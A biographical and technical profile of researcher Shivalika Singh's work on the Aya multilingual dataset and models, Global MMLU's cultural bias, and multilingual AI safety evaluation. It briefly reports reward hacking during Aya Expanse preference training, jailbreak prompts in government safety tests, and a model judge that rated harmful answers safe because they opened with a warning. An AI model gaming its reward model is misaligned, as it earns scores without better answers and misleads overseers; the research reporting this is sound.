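# Shivalika Singh: work on multilingual AI and evaluation at Cohere Labs

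## Early work and the route to Cohere Labs

Shivalika Singh is a machine learning researcher who works on giving AI models good training data in many languages and on comparing the models fairly. Most of this work comes from Cohere Labs, the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models. Singh is first author of three of the lab's papers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of requests and answers from fluent speakers of 65 languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) shows how heavily a popular exam for AI models relies on knowledge of Western culture. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best-known public ranking of chatbots favoured a few large companies.

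A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. The scores can come from a benchmark or from other sources, such as users' votes. Singh and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that benchmarks influence research directions and funding as well as showing which ideas work. They begin the paper with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

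Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on pairs of requests and good answers, so that it follows requests. Before this, the model has only learned to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question may well be another question. The pairs can be as simple as a request to solve 2 + 2 and the answer 4, an example from *The Aya Movement at a glance*, a slide deck from Cohere Labs under its earlier name, Cohere For AI. According to the deck, 73% of instruction-tuning datasets are mainly English.

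A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models, though it may have many speakers. According to the deck, Irish, with about 200,000 speakers, has 5,235 research papers per million speakers, while Hausa, with about 70 million, has 1.5. Papers are only a proxy for data, but a gap this large still supports the distinction. Speakers of low-resource languages often lack computing power as well as data, so they can't easily close the gap themselves. Singh and colleagues call this a "double bind" in the Aya paper.

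### Image segmentation and open-source software

Singh's earlier public work was mostly about images and is on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts publicly available models, datasets and demonstrations. In spring 2024, Singh's older Hugging Face profile listed machine learning systems, computer vision, natural language processing and efficiency as interests. A second profile lists Singh as a member of the Hugging Face Fellows, a group for contributors to the open-source projects around the company, and of a group for Keras, a software library for neural networks. Neither the profiles nor the author lines of the three papers list a university or an earlier employer.

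Singh's best-documented early work is a contribution to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library of model code. Hugging Face's *Mask2Former* documentation page credits Singh and Alara Dirik with adding that model, which entered the library on 16 January 2023. Bowen Cheng and four co-authors had designed Mask2Former and released it in December 2021.

Mask2Former does image segmentation, which means sorting the pixels of a picture into groups. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, such as road or sky. Instance segmentation separates individual objects, such as two overlapping cars. Panoptic segmentation does both. Researchers had tended to build a different architecture for each of these tasks, and Cheng and colleagues wanted one that would handle all three.

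Their model first uses one network to extract visual features from the picture and a second component to bring them back to a finer resolution. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then processes a set of "queries", 100 by default. Each query produces one proposal, which consists of a mask covering some region of the picture and a label for what the region contains, or a label meaning "no object". The new idea was masked attention, in which the model refines each proposal using only the part of the picture inside its current mask, rather than the whole image. Cheng and colleagues reported better results than the best specialised models, including a record 57.8 on the standard quality score for panoptic segmentation on COCO, a common set of test pictures.

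None of that was Singh's or Dirik's invention. What they did was make the model usable by people who had not read the paper, and this takes more than uploading a file. Research code normally arrives as a separate project with conventions of its own, and a contributor has to rebuild it in the library's format. For Mask2Former this meant:

- a configuration class, which stores settings such as the number of queries and layers, or how much each kind of error counts in training;
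- a bare model class that returns the network's internal features, and a fuller one that returns masks and labels and computes the training error when the user supplies correct answers;
- an image processor, which prepares pictures on the way in and turns raw predictions into a finished segmentation map on the way out;
- documentation of every input, output and setting.

The contributor also has to convert the original trained weights and check that the new code gives the same results as the old. Even the last step of processing is detailed. In an older version of the Hugging Face documentation, each of the three tasks has its own function for this step, and the panoptic one has an option to merge separate patches of something like sky into one region.

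On 19 January 2023, three days after the model was added, Singh published an article on the site about Mask2Former and a newer rival, OneFormer. The two differ mainly in training. Mask2Former has one architecture for all three tasks, but users still train a separate copy for each. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *OneFormer*, trained a single model once and gave it an extra input that specifies the task. They reported that it beat the separately trained Mask2Former models on all three tasks and on three sets of test images.

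The next article on Singh's Hugging Face page, published nearly two years later, is a long explanation of Aya Expanse, a family of multilingual models from Cohere. There is little public record of why Singh moved from images to language. The older Hugging Face profile shows that they marked BLOOM, an open multilingual model, as a favourite in 2022, and xP3, a multilingual instruction-tuning dataset, in about spring 2023. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that their interest in languages overlapped with their work on images.

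### Cohere For AI and its community

Cohere Labs was called Cohere For AI until early 2025. Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024) described it as the nonprofit research lab at Cohere. Cohere marked the lab's second anniversary with a post in July 2024, so it must have started around the middle of 2022. In practice, little separated the lab from the company. Senior researchers at the lab used Cohere email addresses, and Cohere employees regularly appear as co-authors on its papers.

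The community around the lab set it apart from most corporate research groups. The current sign-up page, Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community*, invites applications from researchers, engineers, linguists, social scientists and "lifelong learners", and lists members from more than 100 countries. The lab kept this community distinct from its staff. Members' projects have their own Hugging Face space, Cohere Labs Community, and staff-led projects are hosted elsewhere.

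Cohere Labs' *Community Researchers* page, which lists members' publications, also describes how some members got involved. In July 2022 Sara Hooker, who led the lab, posted in a Discord channel for finding collaborators, looking for one more person to help with a project on ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are pooled. Wei-Yin Ko, who was looking for a first machine learning research project, replied and worked on it with two other members, Daniel D'souza and Karina Nguyen. They expected to measure gains in accuracy. The overall gains were small, but most were in the image classes that a single model handled worst, so the group turned the project into a study of fairness. A workshop at NeurIPS 2023, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper.

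Members could also start projects themselves. In April 2024 Nahid Alam proposed a version of the lab's Aya language model that could handle images, found two co-leads in the community, and produced a model called Maya.

Cohere often tells these stories. One Cohere Labs post follows two newcomers, Ram Kadiyala and Jebish Purbey, who were leading international collaborations within two years of joining. The post advertises the company's own programme, so it features people who did well and doesn't show how many members joined and then stopped taking part. Still, the author lists of later papers confirm that the route existed. By February 2024 Ko was publishing as a Cohere employee, and D'souza, a community member on the Aya paper, had the lab's own affiliation by 2025.

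The Aya project was the community's largest undertaking. After an introductory call in January 2023, the same month as Singh's Mask2Former work, the organisers set up three technical teams. Most participants instead wrote examples and reviewed those of others. Cohere For AI publicly called for volunteers fluent in languages other than English to do this work (*About Aya*, 2023). Singh belonged to the much smaller core team, whose work included building the interface, running the baseline experiments and coordinating regional contributors. Cohere For AI doesn't say who did which of these jobs, so Singh's exact share is unclear.

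### From community member to staff

Nobody seems to have announced Singh's move onto the staff, but the affiliation lines of the papers allow a fairly good estimate.

The Aya paper of February 2024 lists Singh under "Cohere For AI Community", along with 13 of the other 32 authors. Four authors were at the lab itself and six elsewhere in Cohere. Singh was a corresponding author with Hooker and Marzieh Fadaee, who gave company addresses, while Singh gave a personal one. Cohere Labs also lists Singh among its "Community Researchers", a title for people who publish with the community as their only affiliation. Singh may have had a job at the time, but the paper gives no other affiliation for them.

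*Global MMLU*, a paper from December 2024, lists Singh at Cohere For AI itself, with a Cohere address. Singh therefore moved there between February and December 2024.

Singh was probably on Cohere's staff by October 2024, when the company released the Aya Expanse models. The slide deck from Cohere For AI lists Singh in the core team, separately from the "wider" contributors at the lab and the company, and Singh was listed with a company address within two months. The deck doesn't prove employment, because it doesn't give affiliations for the core team. Author lines can also mislead, since researchers sometimes keep an old affiliation on work they did before changing jobs. None of these documents gives a job title for Singh.

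The affiliations on Singh's papers also show when the lab changed its name. A February 2025 revision of *Global MMLU* still lists Cohere For AI, while *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2025, lists Cohere Labs.

### Collaborators and a change of leadership

Hooker is the last author on all three of Singh's first-author papers. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work on a paper, and the last author is usually the senior person who directed it. On *Global MMLU*, Hooker shared the title of principal senior advisor with Beyza Ermis, another researcher at the lab.

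Fadaee is also an author on all three, and a corresponding author on the first and the last. Slator's *How Cohere Built Its Multilingual Generative AI Model Aya* describes Fadaee as a senior research scientist at Cohere in March 2024, and reports that Fadaee presented the Aya results in a keynote at a language-industry conference that month. Ahmet Üstün worked more on the models themselves. Üstün was first author of the paper on the first Aya model, which Singh co-authored and which accompanied the dataset paper. Üstün later worked with Singh on the core team for Aya Expanse and on *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

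Hooker left in 2025, and Fadaee, who has worked with Singh since the Aya dataset, now runs Cohere Labs.

It is less clear whether Singh still works there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) lists Singh at Cohere Labs, with a company address. The last documented link to the lab is from May 2025, when it released two more papers that Singh co-wrote, one on Aya Vision, a family of models that handle images as well as text, and one on what the gap between languages means for AI safety. Other papers' citations of the 2026 report on Tiny Aya, the lab's family of small multilingual models, don't include Singh as an author. Singh is also not among the 13 Cohere mentors for community projects named in Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya in the wild*, a July 2026 post. These absences are weak evidence that Singh has left, because the post doesn't name Fadaee as a mentor either, and a researcher can easily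 not be involved in one model release.

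## The Aya project: data and models for many languages

The cheapest way to get instruction-tuning data in another language is to machine-translate English data, but translation errors can ruin examples. Singh and colleagues cite the prompt "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". Bleak is a fish, but a translation model rendered the two options in Spanish as "discouraged or tired", so the question no longer had an answer. A model trained on such pairs also learns from the mistakes. Even a perfectly translated question can be out of place in the new language, as one about American football would be in Telugu.

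The other common method was templating, in which a program adds a fixed instruction to each entry of an existing dataset, such as asking whether a tweet is positive or negative. This produces a lot of data, but the instructions are repetitive and the answers are often short. The templated dataset xP3 had 81 million examples in 46 languages, but its instructions were all in English.

The organisers of Aya wanted fluent speakers to write the data themselves. Collection ran from June to December 2023.

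### Collecting the Aya Dataset

Six volunteer regional leads looked for "language ambassadors", native speakers who would recruit and help annotators in their own language. The project had 84 ambassadors in total. Annotators needed no knowledge of AI, and newcomers saw good and bad examples at a weekly introductory meeting. At first, annotators had to sign in through Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries. When the organisers allowed sign-in with Google accounts, people joined from several new countries. Nearly half of users worked in a phone browser.

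On the website, annotators picked the languages they knew and could then do three things:

- write a new prompt and its answer, preferably about their own culture, history or region;
- give an existing pair a thumbs up or down and improve it, whether it came from another contributor, a template or a stock of about a million machine-translated pairs;
- rate somebody else's edit from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better).

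Halfway through, the organisers introduced an "Aya Score" to reward quality as well as quantity. For each annotator it was

Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

where E is the number of edits, Q the average peer rating for quality, and C the number of new pairs. T counts the new pairs that other people had voted on, and T₊ those that got a thumbs up. Someone with 100 edits, an average rating of 4 and 50 new pairs with 80% approval would score 100 + 40 = 140. With an average rating of 3 or below, edits earned nothing. Contributions became longer and more frequent after the change, though the guidelines also told people to turn short answers into full sentences, so the extra length is weak evidence of better quality.

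The release includes all new pairs in any language with at least 50 contributions, plus edits that changed at least five characters. Reviewers could add a better version of a bad pair, but their votes didn't remove the original. Singh and colleagues found one contributor with 3,684 contributions who had pasted in a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, with no instruction.

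In one Malay example from the dataset, a contributor typed the prompt "Apakah nasi lemak?" ("What is nasi lemak?") and an answer of a few sentences describing the traditional Malay dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, where people eat it and the pandan leaves that cooks sometimes add. Other Malay speakers could then vote on the pair and improve it on the site, and another reviewer could rate any edit. In the format on the dataset's data card, the released record contains the prompt, the answer and the name of the language. A substantial edit would become a separate record.

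The finished dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Of the pairs, 138,844 are new and the rest are edits. The paper lists 2,997 registered users in 119 countries, while the data card lists 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, perhaps because some people registered but never contributed. Singh shares first authorship of the paper with other team members.

There were no quotas, and the number of pairs per language varies widely. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79, which is too few to teach a model much. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each depended on a single volunteer. Some of this variation was outside anyone's control. For example, a group of 35 Burmese speakers started well but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar.

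Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a language's data can reflect a narrow outlook when it comes from only a handful of annotators. The French examples might cover France well but include little about Quebec, Togo or Senegal. The site also had no way to flag offensive text or to correct a wrong language label.

Annotators approved about 81% of the new Aya pairs they voted on, compared with about 50% for xP3. This is consistent with the case for human-written data, but the voters were the project's own contributors, and the project's guidelines favoured full sentences, which template data such as xP3 often lacks.

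### The Collection and the Evaluation Suite

The project released two other sets of data under similar names. The Aya Collection is about 2,500 times the size of the Dataset, with 513 million examples in 114 languages. Programs produced most of it by applying templates to 44 existing datasets and translating 19 others. The templates improve on xP3 because fluent speakers wrote them in their own languages. For example, one set of Telugu templates turns a collection of recipes into requests to explain how to cook each dish. The translations come from NLLB, a translation model for about 200 languages. They have the weaknesses that the Dataset was meant to avoid, but they cover languages for which there was almost no other data.

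The Aya Evaluation Suite is for testing models on open-ended requests. It has three parts:

- 250 prompts in each of seven languages, which contributors wrote from scratch;
- 200 English prompts in machine translation into 101 languages, after reviewers had removed those that depended on local knowledge;
- the same 200 prompts in six languages, with corrections by paid professionals.

The professionals corrected 41% of the machine-translated Arabic prompts, 84.5% of the French and 86.5% of the Russian. Most of the French changes were small, but the Russian ones amounted to more than a third of the words. All six corrected languages are fairly well-resourced, so the uncorrected prompts in languages with less data may well be worse.

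### The 101-language model

The lab released the first Aya model alongside the dataset in February 2024. To build it, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024, *Aya Model*) instruction-tuned mT5, an older 13-billion-parameter model already trained on text in 101 languages. They used 203 million examples. About half of the languages were low-resource, and 21.5% of the data was English.

| Training data | Examples | Share in low-resource languages |
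|---|---|---|
| xP3x, an extension of xP3 | 168 million | 13.6% |
| Aya Collection, templated part | 18.9 million | 5.2% |
| Aya Collection, translated part | 7.5 million | 50.9% |
| ShareGPT-Command, model-written answers in translation | 6.8 million | 50.9% |
| Other datasets with commercial licences | 1.65 million | 2.0% |
| Aya Dataset | 199,500 | 56.2% |

The volunteers' writing made up about 0.1% of the examples. The researchers tried weighting the sources differently in training so that the largest would not dominate. At least two people inspected every xP3x template, and the researchers removed half of the English ones and over a third of the others, mostly for very short answers, near-duplicates or errors.

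The main comparison was with mT0x, a version of an earlier multilingual model that the team had trained on xP3x to cover the same 101 languages. Aya scored 13.1% higher in relative terms on tasks with a fixed choice of answers and 11.7% higher on tasks that require writing. Human judges in seven languages preferred Aya's answers 75% of the time. Because mT0x covered the same languages, these results are good evidence that the new data mixture helped, but much weaker evidence of how Aya compared with the best models of the time. Extra safety training reduced harmful answers to malicious prompts by 78–89%, according to human experts.

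Three months later the lab had a much better model, Aya 23. The *Aya 23 technical report* shows that the 8-billion-parameter version won 82.4% of comparisons with the larger 101-language model across ten languages and lost 14.3%. Singh did not co-author the report, but Aya 23 set the direction for the models they worked on next.

### Aya Expanse and the turn to fewer languages

Aya 23 covers 23 languages. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team had concluded that adding many languages was hurting performance, so it chose to cover fewer languages better. A model has a limited number of parameters, and every language takes up some of them.

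Under the classification in the Aya Dataset paper, 17 of the 23 languages are high-resource, six are mid-resource and none is low-resource, so the selection leaves out speakers Aya had set out to help. Malagasy, the language with the most entries in the Dataset, is not among the 23.

Aya Expanse, from October 2024, kept the same 23 languages. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, built on Cohere's commercial Command models using three methods. Singh is listed second on the report and is one of four people marked as first authors.

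The first is "data arbitrage". Developers often train a new model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, but no teacher is best in every language. The team therefore trained a pool of models for different groups of languages and had all of them answer each prompt. A reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, then selected the best one.

The team then used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. They began with the best and worst answers from the arbitrage stage, then ran three rounds on fresh answers from the model itself. Further rounds brought little improvement and sometimes led to reward hacking, where a model earns higher scores from the reward model without improving its answers.

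The third method, merging, averages the parameters of several trained models. The team trained separate models for different language families, with English, Spanish and French in every group, and merged them at each stage. Merging helped the 32-billion-parameter model up to three times as much as the small one.

To compare the results, the team built m-ArenaHard. They took 500 hard English prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto and translated them into the other 22 languages with Google Translate. Arena-Hard-Auto is a test set from the group behind Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. In m-ArenaHard, two models answer each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picks the better answer. A win rate of 50% means the models performed equally well.

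The earlier Aya 23 8B won 39.1% of comparisons with Google's Gemma 2 9B. Arbitrage raised its win rate to 48.2%, merging added 5.1 points, and preference training added another 7.1, for a final rate of 60.4%. The larger Aya Expanse won 76.6% of comparisons with Mixtral 8x22B and 54.0% with Llama 3.1 70B, both of which have more than twice as many parameters. It narrowly beat its closest rivals, winning 53.6% of comparisons with Qwen 2.5 32B and 51.8% with Gemma 2 27B.

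### What a model judge can miss

Using a model as the judge makes it affordable to test 23 languages at once, and Dang and colleagues cite earlier results in which such judges mostly agreed with people. But they also found that scores depend on which model is the judge. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, Aya Expanse 8B's win rate against Gemma 2 9B was 9.3 points higher than with GPT-4o, and the bias in its favour reached about 10 points elsewhere. They were right to report the less flattering GPT-4o figures, but GPT-4o may be biased too, and a four-point bias would be enough to erase the larger Aya Expanse model's leads over Qwen and Gemma.

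Any such judge can also reward a fluent, well-organised answer that contains a false claim, particularly about a place or custom it has little information about. It may also miss phrasing that a native speaker would find stilted. Preference training adds to the risk because one model's preferences shape the training and another's decide the score. If both favour long answers, for example, the win rate can rise without users being any better off. m-ArenaHard also relies on uncorrected machine translation, so some of its prompts may have the same faults that professionals had to fix in the Aya Evaluation Suite.

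Aya Expanse's results were more mixed on tests with fixed answers. On *Global MMLU*, the multilingual general-knowledge exam from Singh's other 2024 paper, Aya Expanse 8B scored 53.7% to Gemma 2 9B's 62.6%, although GPT-4o had preferred Aya's answers. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.9%, behind Qwen 2.5 32B at 75.0%. But Aya Expanse 8B led its size class in school mathematics, with 67.0%, and both sizes led in translation.

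The licence also became stricter. Anyone may use the 101-language model commercially, but Cohere's *Aya Expanse 32B* model card allows only non-commercial use.

### Aya Vision

The next family of models, described in *Aya Vision* (Dash, Nan and colleagues, 2025), added images, again in 23 languages and two sizes. Singh is the paper's fifth author. The team began with 2.29 million English examples, each with a request about one or more images. The answers were very short, so a teacher model rewrote them, increasing their average length from 14 words to 100. A second model checked the new answers against the originals, and the team discarded the 3.2% that failed.

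NLLB then translated the examples, and a larger language model corrected the translations. In one Chinese example, NLLB had translated "French press", the coffee maker, as "French media", and the larger model fixed the error. By the team's measure, these corrections raised translation quality by 11.24%. Five years earlier, a person would have had to make them, and Aya volunteers were still doing this kind of work by hand in 2023.

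Training a language model to handle images tends to worsen its performance on text. The team countered this by merging the image model with a text model, which improved win rates by up to 50.2% on text and 20.5% on images compared with the unmerged version.

Dash and colleagues report win rates of up to 79% for the smaller model and 72.4% for the larger. But according to *Equally Fluent in Many Languages*, the larger model won between 50% and 64% of comparisons on AyaVisionBench, the team's own test, so it was only level with some rivals. The Chatbot Arena experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also included Aya Vision models.

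### Later tests and Tiny Aya

Outside researchers have since used the models and data. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, used Aya Expanse 32B instead of the newer Gemma 3 27B, partly for variety but also because Aya Expanse did better in more language pairs, which supports the original translation results.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) includes a test of a basic requirement, whether a model produces text in the language the researchers want. With a simple baseline method, Aya Expanse 8B scored close to 100 in most languages, including Danish, which is not among the 23 languages the model officially supports. It scored 69 in Kazakh and about 6 in Tibetan.

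*Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) extended the Aya Vision test to six languages of Southeast Asia, including Burmese and Tamil. Annotators corrected machine translations of the test's 135 questions.

In 2026 the lab returned to covering more languages with Tiny Aya, which is not Singh's work. The models have 3.35 billion parameters and support more than 70 languages, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026). *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters. Tiny Aya was strongest in the languages with the most data and underperformed in those with moderate or small amounts.

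## Global MMLU and cultural bias in tests

A developer who wants to find out how well a model works in Telugu or Swahili needs test questions in that language, but few exist. The usual shortcut is to translate MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The most widely used translation before Singh's study covered 26 languages and was generated by ChatGPT.

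In *Global MMLU*, Singh and colleagues separate two faults in this practice. One is bad translation, as with the fish called bleak. The other is cultural bias, which remains even when the translation is perfect. MMLU has a subject on American history, and many of its law and politics questions are also about the United States. Answering them well in Yoruba shows that a model can read Yoruba and knows about America, but not that it knows anything a Yoruba speaker is likely to ask about.

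### Labelling the questions

To measure the second fault, 200 annotators, some of them paid professionals and the rest volunteers, reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. They judged whether a correct answer depended on any of three kinds of knowledge:

- cultural knowledge, meaning the beliefs, customs or arts of a particular group (one question is about a stage of "White racial identity");
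- geographical or regional knowledge (one asks which statement about voting behaviour in the United States is wrong);
- dialect knowledge, meaning regional English (one asks about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop" business).

A question that needs any of these is labeled "culturally sensitive", and the rest are "culturally agnostic". The dialect example shows how broad the "culturally sensitive" label is. That question is about opportunity cost, which is the same idea everywhere, and a translator could replace "Mom & Pop" with the local phrase for a family shop.

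At least three people reviewed each question, and some questions had ten reviewers. A question received a label if at least half of its reviewers applied it, so a tie counted as sensitive. Agreement was high in most subjects. It was lowest in Moral Scenarios, where every sampled question received a label, at least partly because the instructions refer to moral standards "in the US".

This method identified 792 questions, or 28%, as culturally sensitive. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% were about Europe, 84.9% in total. Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were for Western culture and 4% were for South Asian culture, the next largest group. Nearly three-quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

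The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight, which MMLU doesn't, so the share in the full test may be somewhat different. It also averages over very different subjects, since about 68% of humanities questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3% in science and mathematics. A translated algebra question is a reasonable test in any language if the translation is sound.

### The released test

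Global MMLU contains all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions in 42 languages. Singh and colleagues started with Google Translate, partly because language models tend to favour their own text, so a model used to translate the test could have had an advantage on it. They then added as much human work as they could get.

| Source of the translation | Languages |
|---|---|
| Google Translate, with corrections by paid professionals | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
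| Professional translations that OpenAI had already released | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Google Translate, with some corrections by volunteers | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
| Google Translate only | Dutch, Filipino, Greek, Hausa, Hebrew, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Lithuanian, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Polish, Serbian, Shona, Somali, Swedish |
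| English original | English |

Volunteers came from a community much like the one that built the Aya Dataset, and their effort was again uneven. They edited an average of 362 questions per language in 11 languages, so most of the test in those languages is still unedited Google Translate output. Eight of the 13 low-resource languages have no human corrections, though corrections would probably help low-resource languages most.

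In French, models generally did better on human translations of the culturally sensitive questions than on machine translations, but in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translations. Singh and colleagues suggest that much of the models' Yoruba training data was machine-translated, so the machine-translated test resembled it more closely. If so, machine-translated tests can overstate how good a model would seem to people who speak the language.

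A smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, has 200 questions of each type in 15 languages. People translated or corrected all the questions except the English originals.

### How the rankings moved

The study compares 14 models from nine families. For each language, Singh and colleagues ranked the models on the full annotated sample, then again on each type of question. On culturally agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving a total of 3.7 places. The averages were higher on culturally sensitive questions, at 5.7 models and 7.3 places. In Chinese, 12 of the 14 models changed rank. The largest single drop was in Malagasy, where Qwen 2.5 32B fell five places.

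A change in rank does not necessarily mean a large difference in ability. In English, Aya Expanse 32B rose one place on the culturally sensitive questions and Qwen 2.5 32B fell one, although Qwen scored well above Aya on Global MMLU as a whole (75.0% to 66.9%, averaged across languages, according to the Aya Expanse report). The only other models that changed rank in English were Llama 3.1 70B, which rose one place, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, which fell one. Most likely, Aya passed the small Qwen model and Llama passed the large one, so Aya and Qwen 32B never swapped places.

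A few answers can be enough to cause swaps like these. With 792 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and models ranked next to each other often differ by less than that.

Two features of the design also make the culturally sensitive rankings look more volatile. First, agnostic questions make up 72% of the baseline sample, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the baseline ranking. Second, humanities and social sciences supply 82% of the sensitive questions, while science and mathematics supply 45% of the agnostic ones. A model that is strong in mathematics but average in history will therefore rank lower on the sensitive set, regardless of what it knows about other cultures. This mix of subjects probably also explains why models scored higher on the sensitive questions. The large open-weight models scored 66.8% on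 those and 61.6% on the agnostic ones.

Global MMLU Lite removes much of this imbalance, and the results change. Singh and colleagues point out that models do worse on its sensitive questions and that their scores on these vary more between languages. The rank changes in their table for Lite add up to 56 places on agnostic questions and 40 on sensitive ones, the reverse of the pattern in the full test. Both totals are very noisy, since Lite has only 200 questions of each type. Still, the claim that cultural questions change the rankings is weaker than the headline averages suggest. The evidence that MMLU leans heavily towards the United States is much stronger and doesn't depend on the rankings.

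Singh and colleagues recommend that developers report scores on culturally sensitive questions separately from scores on the rest. They note that Cohere's own Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rank higher on the sensitive questions, so the company has an interest in this recommendation. The advice is still sound, because a single average doesn't show which kind of knowledge produced the score.

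### Can labels fix an American exam?

The main objection to Global MMLU is that it remains an American exam despite its labels. Developers can use the labels to set aside culturally sensitive questions, which leaves a fairer test of shared academic knowledge, but the labels don't add the missing questions about subjects such as Yoruba proverbs or Vietnamese law. The name "culturally sensitive" can also mislead, since a high score on that set in Hindi mostly reflects knowledge of the United States.

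Singh and colleagues largely accept this. In the version of the study for ACL 2025, a major conference on language technology, they acknowledge that the test keeps the original English-centred questions and adds none about other cultures. They write that identifying cultural sensitivity "does not guarantee cultural inclusion".

The alternative is to start from material in the local language. INCLUDE (2024), a test Singh also co-wrote, draws on local exams in 44 languages. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), another paper Singh co-wrote, uses the same approach to test how well models handle images. Its multiple-choice questions come from real exams in 18 countries, from high school to professional level, and cover 14 domains, including medicine, sociology and driving licences.

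Global PIQA (2025) tests everyday physical common sense, such as which of two ways of doing a practical task would work, instead of using exam questions. Its contributors wrote the questions by hand in more than 100 languages, and many involve local foods or customs.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of test material affects the result. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, varied the language of a question and its cultural setting separately, and found that models did better when the two matched. Scores on a translated American exam may therefore understate how well a model can answer people who ask in their own language about their own country.

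Local tests, though, make it harder to compare a model's performance across languages. A Japanese driving exam and a Brazilian one differ in difficulty, so a gap in scores may come from the exams rather than the model. Translation keeps the questions the same, so it is better for comparing languages. Local material is better for finding out whether a model is useful in a particular place, so developers with enough resources should use both.

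Neither approach protects against mistakes in the original test. Global MMLU translates the English MMLU questions, so an error in the English answer key can appear in 42 languages. MMLU-Redux rechecked 3,000 of the English questions for errors.

### The language gap as a safety problem

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) is the clearest statement on AI safety that Singh has co-authored, though they are one of many authors. It is an overview for policymakers and researchers, not a new experiment. Singh and co-authors argue that models are less capable and less safe outside a handful of dominant languages, and that the gap tends to grow because languages with little data get worse models and fewer tests, which leaves developers with less to build on. Weak safeguards in one language also put speakers of other languages at risk, because anyone can translate a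 harmful request into that language.

The paper draws on earlier research, much of it from Cohere Labs, and presents Global MMLU and INCLUDE as ways to measure the gap. It recommends that governments support the creation of multilingual datasets and research on languages other than English, and encourage developers to be open about which languages their models serve. These proposals are modest and suit a lab that makes multilingual datasets and models. They would help outside researchers find failures but wouldn't require developers to fix them.

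Other work supports the diagnosis. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing bias towards English. Several of the researchers were at Cohere Labs, so their support isn't fully independent. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026), a position paper that cites *The Multilingual Divide*, adds that safeguards often arrive later than language ability and rely on translated data, with fewer human raters and less adversarial testing.

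### What governments found

In January 2026, government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other places ran a more direct test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that they translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A model judged the answers, and people then checked its verdicts.

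The gap was smaller than *The Multilingual Divide* might suggest. Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, and every language was within about 10–15% of English. The models were weakest on jailbreaking prompts, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy prompts, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best other language.

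Japanese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The two models' results for Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points, far more than the typical gap between languages. This suggests that a developer's choices matter at least as much as the language, which is encouraging because developers can change them. The first Aya model's safety training, which sharply reduced harmful answers, is further evidence that these choices matter.

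These figures are only indicative, because Vij and colleagues report a single run per language and few annotators, and neither model was among the most capable by 2026. The exercise also included few languages for which data is scarce, so it hardly tests the claim about the languages where Singh and co-authors expect the worst problems. A companion exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, but its eight translated languages were mostly the same.

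The participants found the same two faults that Singh and colleagues had found in MMLU. Machine translation into Cantonese needed heavy correction because it kept producing Mandarin. A prompt about *The Waste Land*, meant to test whether a model would help with copyright infringement, was harmless by Canadian standards because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. The team concluded that prompts need to be adapted to each culture as well as translated.

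The model judge was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge rated the answer safe because of the warning. Aya Expanse's evaluation had a similar weakness, since a model also chose the winners, but it is more serious here because a judge that misses harmful answers makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

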